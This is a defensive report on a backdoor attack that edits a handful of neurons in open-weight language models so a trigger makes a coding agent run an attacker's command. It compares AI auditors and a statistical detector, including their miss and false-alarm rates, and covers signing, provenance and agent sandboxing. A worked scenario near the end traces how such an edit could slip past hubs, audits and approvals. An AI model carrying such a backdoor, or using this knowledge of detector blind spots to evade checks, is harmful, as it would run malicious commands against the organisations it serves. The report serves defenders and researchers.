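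Press reports give different numbers of neurons because the demonstration and the paper's main tests used different edits. The demonstration changed ten neurons, the figure TechRadar gives, and ITPro also reports that "just ten neurons" could be enough. Help Net Security's "fewer than 10" matches the main tests, which changed six neurons in Qwen and seven in Nemotron. Both figures are correct, since the number grows with the length of the command in tokens. Ten neurons do not make a stronger backdoor than six, and neither number is a minimum or maximum for the attack.

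## How well the edits could be detected

The simplest way to find a Lazarus edit is to subtract the original model's weights from those of the suspect copy, as contestants did with Jane Street's warm-up model. If someone edited seven neurons in an official release of Nemotron, the copy would differ from the original only in a few small groups of weights in one layer. The comparison doesn't require knowing the trigger or the payload, or even running the model.

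Most modified copies also differ from the original for legitimate reasons. Zeng and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and quantization change weights broadly, while their backdoor changes a few weights by a lot. If fine-tuning had shifted every neuron's weights in a layer by about 1 per cent, and someone had also replaced the weights of seven neurons, a program that ranked the layer's 12,000 neurons by how much they had changed would put those seven at the top, far ahead of the rest.

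This reasoning is convincing, but Zeng and colleagues ran their detection tests without the originals, so they did not measure how often such a comparison succeeds. The closest evidence comes from backdoors that other researchers planted by fine-tuning, and those are probably harder to find in the weights.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtracted the original weights from those of backdoored models and calculated the main directions of the change. They then monitored each model as it ran and flagged text that produced unusual activity along those directions. Across nine setups, this caught 93 to 100 per cent of inputs with a trigger and wrongly flagged less than 1 per cent of ordinary ones. They also tried the method without the original weights, analysing the model's full weights instead of the difference. Detection then ranged from perfect in some models to little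 better than chance in others.

A comparison can also give clues about what a backdoor does, as the dots and Os did in Jane Street's contest. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) similarly ranked the tokens that best matched the main directions of the change. They tested backdoored versions of a Qwen model with about four billion weights, and their best method put a revealing word among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. However, they knew which words to look for, and a real auditor would have to recognise them. The approach might suit Lazarus, since each edited neuron makes one token of the payload more likely, but the researchers did not test edits of that kind.

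A comparison shows what someone changed, but not why. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods often ranked the trigger first or second in a backdoored model, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control. The method was finding text that the model had seen in training, whether or not there was a backdoor. Similarly, a large change to a few neurons is a good reason to investigate a checkpoint but doesn't prove that the change is malicious.

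The comparison also requires the original, unmodified model. An uploader may not say which model a copy came from, and an insider at a developer may have altered the version that everyone treats as the original. Signed records of a model's origin can help. Help Net Security quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos as saying that reliable detection requires the unmodified weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. He and his colleagues still tested how well a defender could detect edits without those weights.

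### Two AI models as auditors

Zeng and colleagues tested two detection methods, AI auditors and a statistical detector, on the same 217 checkpoints. Of these, 114 contained a backdoor. The team had made 108 of them while tuning the attack, and the other six were of the cruder version, one for each combination of model and trigger type. The remaining 103 checkpoints were unedited public models, including the original Nemotron, Qwen and Gemma. Microsoft's February scanner looks for text that a model memorised during poisoned training, but these two methods can work from the weights alone.

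The auditors were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each started a new session for every checkpoint, with the same instructions and a two-hour limit. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, but it had no original to compare the checkpoint with, no access to the other checkpoints or outside sources, and no information about the trigger, the payload or the location of any edit. At the end of the session, the auditor had to label the checkpoint tampered, clean or undetermined.

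| Auditor | Checkpoints | Called tampered | Called clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (73%) | 0 | 31 (27%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 (1%) | 0 | 102 (99%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56%) | 47 (41%) | 3 (3%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 (2%) | 96 (93%) | 5 (5%) |

The last column includes four audits that failed.

Astra detected edits well, finding nearly three-quarters of the edited checkpoints with only one false alarm. But it never declared a checkpoint clean, so it could not have reassured a company about a downloaded model. This caution is defensible, because failing to find a backdoor in two hours doesn't rule one out. A model hub could treat "no verdict" as a pass, as long as it told users that roughly a quarter of the edited checkpoints in the test would also have passed.

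Opus 5.5 gave a verdict far more often, and its verdicts on clean models were nearly always right. But it also called 47 edited checkpoints clean, so about a third of its "clean" verdicts in the test were wrong. That share would be much lower on a public hub, where most models are presumably clean, but a "clean" verdict would still add little information. If one checkpoint in 1,000 contained a backdoor, a "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 would lower the chance that a given checkpoint had one to about one in 2,300.

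Each auditor examined each checkpoint only once, and a second session might have reached a different verdict. It is also unclear how many edited checkpoints both auditors missed. If they mostly missed different ones, running both would catch considerably more than either did alone.

In an earlier trial, the team used an older model, Claude Opus 5, to inspect the edited Nemotron in one session and the original in another. The instructions for both sessions included an example that happened to name one of the edited neurons. In the edited model, Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons and recovered the identifying text in the payload. In the original, it mistook an attention sink, a normal feature of many models, for tampering. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning, often with very strong internal activity.

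Zeng and colleagues say this trial can't show whether an auditor would find the edit without a hint. Two sessions are also too few to show whether the hint caused the false alarm. The first session suggests that a successful audit can also recover the payload, so a defender would know what command to look for in an agent's logs.

### The statistical detector

An AI audit can take two hours, and the two auditors often disagreed. Zeng and colleagues wanted a check that was easier to repeat, so they studied how AI models identified the edits and turned part of that analysis into measurements an ordinary program can make.

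The detector reduces each checkpoint to five numbers. Two came from the work with AI models and measure whether the overall size of any neuron's weights is unusual for its layer. The researchers derived the other three from their theory of the attack. These apply to the neuron with the largest output weights and measure how extreme those weights are, how closely they point towards one token, and whether the weights that control the neuron's activity are unusually aligned.

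These measurements make sense because an edited neuron needs large weights somewhere to push one token very strongly. Zeng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the combined size of an edited neuron's weights can't fall below a minimum. The proof applies to a simpler check than the one they tested, so it explains why the edit leaves a trace but doesn't guarantee the detector's results.

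The team combined the five numbers using logistic regression, a standard method that gives each measurement a weight and turns the total into a probability. They fitted it on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 were clean. The detector flagged a checkpoint if the estimated probability of an edit was 50 per cent or more.

| Measurements used | Edited checkpoints caught, of 35 | Clean checkpoints wrongly flagged, of 31 |
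|---|---|---|
| Two from the work with AI models | 32 (91%) | 10 (32%) |
| Three from the theory of the attack | 28 (80%) | 3 (10%) |
| All five | 32 (91%) | 3 (10%) |

The two measurements from the work with AI models caught more of the edits but wrongly flagged almost a third of the clean models. Adding the theoretical measurements removed most of those false alarms without losing any detections. No single measurement did as well as all five together. Individually, they caught 25 to 30 of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 to 14 of the clean ones.

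Across all 1,085 pairings of an edited test checkpoint with a clean one, the detector gave the edited checkpoint the higher probability about 98 per cent of the time. A stricter threshold than 50 per cent might therefore reduce the false alarms without missing many more edits. But 31 clean models are far too few to show whether any threshold could bring the false positive rate down to, say, one in 1,000.

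The detector caught 91 per cent of edits and Astra caught 73 per cent, but the detector's false positive rate was about ten times as high. The comparison is rough because Astra examined all 217 checkpoints, while the detector's rates come from only 66.

### False alarms on a model hub

If a hub hosted 10,000 checkpoints and attackers had tampered with 10 of them, the detector would catch about 9 of the 10 at the rates in Microsoft's test. It would also wrongly flag about 967 of the 9,990 clean checkpoints. The hub's staff would have to investigate about 976 flagged checkpoints, fewer than one in 100 of which would contain a backdoor.

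The false alarms outnumber the detections because clean checkpoints are far more common than altered ones. The detector would be much more useful where tampering was likely. If an intruder had altered half of the models in a company's storage, about nine in ten of the detector's flags would be correct.

A hub could also run the detector first and have an AI model audit only the flagged checkpoints. If Astra's mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, it would confirm about 7 of the 9 real backdoors and wrongly confirm about 9 of the 967 false alarms. Staff would then examine about 16 checkpoints instead of 976. With a limit of two hours per audit, these audits would take at most about 2,000 hours of running time, compared with 20,000 hours for the whole collection.

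That estimate is probably optimistic, because a harmless but odd neuron could easily mislead both the detector and the auditor. Zeng and colleagues did not report results for the two methods combined. If a flagged copy's original is available, comparing their weights would probably settle more cases than another audit.

The rates are also uncertain because the test was small. The detector caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 77 to 98 per cent for the detection rate. It wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean checkpoints, which gives an interval of 2 to 26 per cent for the false-alarm rate. On the imaginary hub, the detector could therefore catch 8 to 10 of the tampered checkpoints and wrongly flag about 200 to 2,600 of the clean ones. Even the lowest false-alarm rate in that range would produce about 20 false alarms for every real backdoor.

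Astra's false-alarm rate is also uncertain. One false alarm in 103 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent. At that upper limit, auditing all 10,000 checkpoints would produce more than 500 false alarms.

### Whether the rates would hold for other models and edits

Those ranges account only for chance, and they apply only if the test checkpoints resemble the ones a hub would have to scan, which is doubtful. The same team made the edited training and test checkpoints, using the same method on the same three models. For each edited test checkpoint, the training set contained an average of about 26 other edits to the same model, many of which differed only in the settings used to prepare them. The 35 edited test checkpoints are therefore closer to repeated measurements of a few cases than to 35 separate attacks.

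The choice of checkpoints may also have helped the detector. Every edited checkpoint was a version of Nemotron, Qwen or Gemma, while nearly all of the clean ones were other models. A detector that had partly learned to recognise those three models would have scored well without learning much about tampering. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the AI auditors had no training examples and still found more than half of the edits. A stronger test would leave one of the three models out of the training set, then check whether the detector could tell that model's edited copies from clean ones.

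The false positive rate has a similar problem. The 31 clean models in the test were pretrained models, models trained to follow instructions, and distilled models, which learn to imitate another model. Model hubs also host many quantized and merged copies made by hobbyists. Some of these may have unusual neurons for harmless reasons, and the detector could do better or worse on them than on the models tested.

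*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar detector for LoRA adapters, small add-on files that modify a model. The detector also used logistic regression, on 20 measurements of each adapter's weights. It separated benign from poisoned adapters with 100 per cent accuracy in three model families. The test adapters were new to the detector, but that doesn't show how it would perform on backdoors made by someone else in a different way.

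Results from TrojAI, a much larger research programme on backdoors, are less encouraging. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2020. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when the testers had reference models. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out statistically. Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models.

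Lazarus may be easier to spot than the backdoors in TrojAI, because it makes large changes in a few places. The edited Qwen and Gemma models are fairly large, with about 27 and 31 billion weights, but none of Microsoft's edited checkpoints is the size of the largest open-weight models, which have hundreds of billions.

TrojAI also found that untampered models can develop weaknesses that work like backdoors. For example, an image model whose training images nearly always show cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass to recognize cows, and someone who notices this can exploit it. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. They make false alarms harder to define, because an untampered model that gets flagged may still have a flaw worth fixing.

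Microsoft's post for security staff describes the threat as detectable by leading AI agents. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam objected in ITPro that the article offered "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs" to justify relying on such agents across a large company. The research paper gives detection and false positive rates for both AI auditors and for the statistical detector, but these are laboratory rates. The detection results include no costs, and the two-hour limit on each audit is only a rough guide to what a company would pay.

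Kirkwood's concern about attackers who adapt remains unanswered, because the researchers made all the edited checkpoints themselves and report no detection rate against an opponent who is trying to avoid the detector. Petrowitsch and colleagues point to earlier work showing that backdoors can in principle be undetectable, so a detector's score applies only to the class of backdoors it was tested on. The 91 per cent detection rate is good evidence that a program can find Lazarus edits like Microsoft's, but it doesn't measure how many deliberately hidden edits the same program would miss.

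## Microsoft's advice and the response since November 2026

Any detector will miss some edits, so Microsoft advises people to check a model before they use it and to limit what their agents can do in case the check misses one. Zeng and colleagues warn that "no single audit or safeguard can guarantee safe behavior", and they give separate recommendations to the hubs and vendors that supply models and to the organisations and individuals who run them.

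### Model hubs and vendors

Zeng and colleagues want hubs and vendors to have leading AI agents audit the weights of every model they host or ship, and to compare each modified copy with the model its maker says it came from.

Auditing every model on a large hub would take a long time. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). At the two-hour limit in Microsoft's tests, auditing each model once could take four million hours, or more than five months with a thousand audits running around the clock. Many of those models will never control a terminal, so a hub could start with the ones that people use in agents. Comparing two sets of weights would take much less time.

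The comparison works only if the hub knows the true original. Help Net Security explains that an uploader can falsify a model's documentation, and that a model described as trained from scratch may be a modified copy of another. Cisco has released a free program, the Model Provenance Kit, that checks whether two models share an origin. It compares their designs and, if that doesn't settle the question, looks for patterns in the weights that normally survive fine-tuning.

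A hub could use the kit to find the likely original of a badly documented copy, and then compare the two in detail. On its own, the kit would not expose a Lazarus edit. A copy with seven edited neurons still comes from the original, so the kit would correctly identify the two as related.

Zeng and colleagues also ask hubs to show a model's provenance and audit status before anyone downloads it or uses it through a company's servers. They say hubs should state that third-party checkpoints may be unsafe and that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. Without that warning, an "audited" label could do harm by leading users to give the agent more access than they otherwise would.

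Vendors should test their agent platforms against backdoored models as well as prompt injection, because a platform that blocks injected instructions may still run any command that a backdoored model writes.

Developers who keep their weights private mainly have to worry about their own staff and intruders. *Sign Your Weights* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, says that companies often have loose controls on the storage that holds their fine-tuned models. Every data scientist, several automated accounts and a training program with administrator rights can usually overwrite the files. If any one of their credentials leaks, an outsider can replace the weights without anyone noticing. This is one writer's impression rather than a survey, but few of those accounts probably need to change a finished model, so limiting write access seems like an easy improvement.

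RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) goes much further, setting out 262 security controls to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders. RAND expects a developer to be able to introduce them in six to twelve months, but a small company that fine-tunes one model for its own use is unlikely to try.

### What a signature proves

A checksum shows that a file matches a published code, but an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the code beside it too. Cryptographic signing solves this problem. The publisher keeps a secret key and gives everyone else a matching public key. Software computes a checksum of the finished model and uses the secret key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature belongs to that exact file and that the holder of the secret key made it. If someone changes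 even one weight after signing, the check fails.

A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the file was safe when the publisher signed it. If an insider edited six neurons before the company signed the model, every customer's signature check would still succeed, because the file would not have changed after signing.

This can happen even if everyone at the company is honest. As tianpan.co points out, a company may fine-tune a model that someone else has already poisoned. Its records would then describe its own work accurately but rely on a false account of the original model.

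Attackers have distributed poisoned checkpoints under names that resemble a well-known organisation's, and through maintainers' hijacked accounts. A signature helps against a hijacked account unless the attacker also has the signing key. It helps against a lookalike name only if users check whose key made the signature, because an impostor can sign their own files.

Modified copies need new signatures. Whoever quantizes a model, for example, has to sign the result and say which signed file they started from. If everyone did this, a user could trace a checkpoint back to its original developer and see who made each version and what changes they claimed to have made. Finding any undisclosed changes would still require comparing the weights.

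Microsoft and NVIDIA recommended signing less than four weeks before the Lazarus paper appeared. Scovetta (2026) announced their joint paper for companies that run open-weight models in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security, the joint paper advises these companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming that a file is the one its publisher released before testing how the model behaves. Microsoft and NVIDIA reason that testing cannot establish what a file is. The Lazarus results support this, since the edited copies of Qwen did almost as well as the original on benchmarks.

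The joint paper's advice to companies is to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk. This is a compromise, because many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance and a ban on unsigned models would rule out much of what people download. Recording the risk doesn't stop an attack, but it gives a company a reason to keep the model away from important systems.

The joint paper covers 30 types of risk, and tampering is a small part of it. It also recommends controls that a company can update faster than it can replace a model, including input filters, access restrictions and human oversight. Input filters would do little against Lazarus, but access restrictions and oversight apply to any command the model writes.

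Signing also does little to protect against the poisoned datasets that Minnich and colleagues describe. A company that fine-tunes a model on a poisoned dataset plants the backdoor itself, then signs the backdoored model. A good provenance record would at least list the dataset, so the company could find every affected model once someone discovered the poisoning.

### Microsoft's plans for Foundry

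Microsoft also hosts models on Foundry, a platform where customers choose and run them. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that the company is developing defences there against attacks like Lazarus. These include checking where models come from, scanning containers (packages that hold a model and the software it needs) and admitting only trusted publishers. Microsoft is also working on automatic weight analysis, tools for simulating attacks, and cryptographic signatures.

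Weight analysis would look for a Lazarus edit directly, while container scanning looks for malicious code in the files around the weights. Microsoft was already scanning prominent Foundry models for malware when it published its trigger scanner in February. Malware scanning is still worth doing because some model files can run code as soon as someone opens them. F5 Labs researchers quoted by Help Net Security warn that attackers have hidden harmful programs in such files.

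Admitting only trusted publishers would keep out an anonymous uploader with an altered copy of Qwen. It wouldn't stop an insider at one of those publishers, and it would probably exclude many of the hobbyists whose compressed and merged models make open weights useful.

### Organisations that run agents

Zeng and colleagues advise organisations and individual users to prefer official releases with a traceable history, and to ask the supplier which model a checkpoint came from, what modifications it has had and what evidence there is of an audit. A high download count is not a substitute for this information, because thousands of people can download a file without any of them examining its weights.

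Microsoft's post for security staff recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared original before use and after each update, Help Net Security reports. A company that checked only the first version could install a backdoor with a later routine update.

The rest of the advice is about limiting the damage if a backdoored model gets through. An agent should have no access to credentials, sensitive files or live systems unless its job requires it. Any code it writes should run in a sandbox with restricted outbound network traffic. The organisation should log the agent's commands, file changes and network connections, and require a person to approve consequential actions.

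Approval is the hardest of these measures to apply. Zeng and colleagues want it before an agent runs a command, changes a file or sends data outside the organisation. The post for security staff recommends it only for high-impact actions, but its examples include running commands. Coding agents mostly run commands, and one request can take hundreds of rounds. Someone who has approved 200 harmless commands is likely to approve the next one without reading it. Many people also use agents so that they can leave them unattended.

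An organisation could instead let the agent read and edit files in its own project freely, and require approval only before it runs a downloaded script, uses a credential or changes a live system. A person might then see five requests a day instead of 500, and would have time to read them. The agent could still damage the project without asking, so this works best if the organisation keeps a copy that the agent can't change.

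These limits make agents somewhat less convenient to use, but they don't depend on anyone finding the backdoor. They also protect against prompt injection and an agent's ordinary mistakes, so organisations would have good reasons to adopt them even if nobody used Lazarus.

### From the altered file to the executed command

Suppose someone edits seven neurons in an open-weight model so that a common server error triggers a command to download and run a script. They upload a compressed copy to a hub, and an engineer at a company downloads it for a coding agent.

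No defender can intervene while the attacker works on their own computer. An insider or intruder who altered a company's stored model would be easier to stop, because strict access controls might keep them out. Checking the model file's signature at each startup could also reveal the change, unless it was made before the company signed the file.

Once the attacker uploads the copy, the hub can compare it with the declared original. Compression has slightly changed most of the weights, but the seven edited neurons should still stand out. If the uploader declared a false original or none, the hub might have to audit the copy without the original, and the better of Microsoft's two AI auditors failed to flag about a quarter of the edited checkpoints.

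A signature check on the downloaded file would show an unfamiliar signer or no signature. This is a reason for caution, but many harmless copies would give the same result, so the engineer might reasonably go ahead.

The company can then compare the weights itself and test the model. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends adding tests that look for hidden triggers. These tests are more likely to detect a trigger that is a common server error than one found only on the company's live systems.

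Some weeks later, a real server returns the error. An input filter doesn't flag it, and the model writes the attacker's command. If the company requires approval, an attentive engineer may wonder why the repair needs a script from an unknown address. Another might approve it, since programmers often install software by running scripts from the web.

If the command runs in a sandbox whose network filter allows connections only to listed addresses, the download fails and so does the attack. The filter would not stop a command that deleted files, because deleting files doesn't need the network. The damage would then depend on which files the agent could change.

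After an attack, logs can help the company find the cause. Investigators would probably suspect prompt injection first. If they found no malicious instruction in anything the agent had read, they could replay the session with the original model. If the original consistently continued the repair at the point where the downloaded copy had written the attacker's command, altered weights would be the likely explanation. The company could then remove the downloaded copy from all its systems and replace any credentials the agent could read.

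Defenders benefit from combining measures that fail for different reasons. Two audits of the weights may well miss the same edits, but a network filter works equally well however subtle the edit is. If an audit missed a quarter of backdoored models and a filter let through one malicious download in ten, about one attack in 40 would get past both.

### Reactions

Microsoft knew of no attacks using Lazarus, so outsiders could judge only the research. ITPro asked two people at Exabeam, which sells security products, for their views on it, and they emphasized different points.

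Gabrielle Hempel, a security operations strategist there, argued that people should distrust AI models as they have learned to distrust other software, which can behave well in testing and still be malicious. She noted that hidden malicious functions are nothing new. She is more concerned that companies increasingly let models run commands, read sensitive information and operate critical infrastructure.

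Her comparison with software is useful for deciding how much to trust a model, but less useful for deciding how to inspect one. A programmer can read source code and see what a suspicious line does, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, which is why much of Microsoft's advice depends on having an original model to compare with.

Commenting on ProjectDiscovery's backdoored Qwen model, the security expert Bruce Schneier had similarly said that AI systems are open to all the supply-chain attacks that affect ordinary software.

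Her colleague Kevin Kirkwood thought the "sleeper agent" framing went further than the evidence, but agreed that the research "warrants preparation". Hubinger and colleagues had used the term in 2024, before Microsoft's research. A Lazarus model has no plan, though the term can suggest that it is planning to act later. Kirkwood's description, a supply-chain attack on a model, is plainer and more useful because it directs attention to where a file came from and who could have changed it.

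Exabeam has a commercial interest in companies taking new threats seriously, which makes Kirkwood's scepticism a little more persuasive. But two employees of one vendor can't represent the views of security specialists in general.

The articles on Lazarus in ITPro, TechRadar and Help Net Security mention no independent replication and no response from Hugging Face or any other hub. In mid-November, the security company CrowdStrike published related work, *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), which presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoors in LoRA adapters before a company uses them. LoRA adapters are add-on files that pass through the same supply chain as models, but Lazarus alters the model itself.
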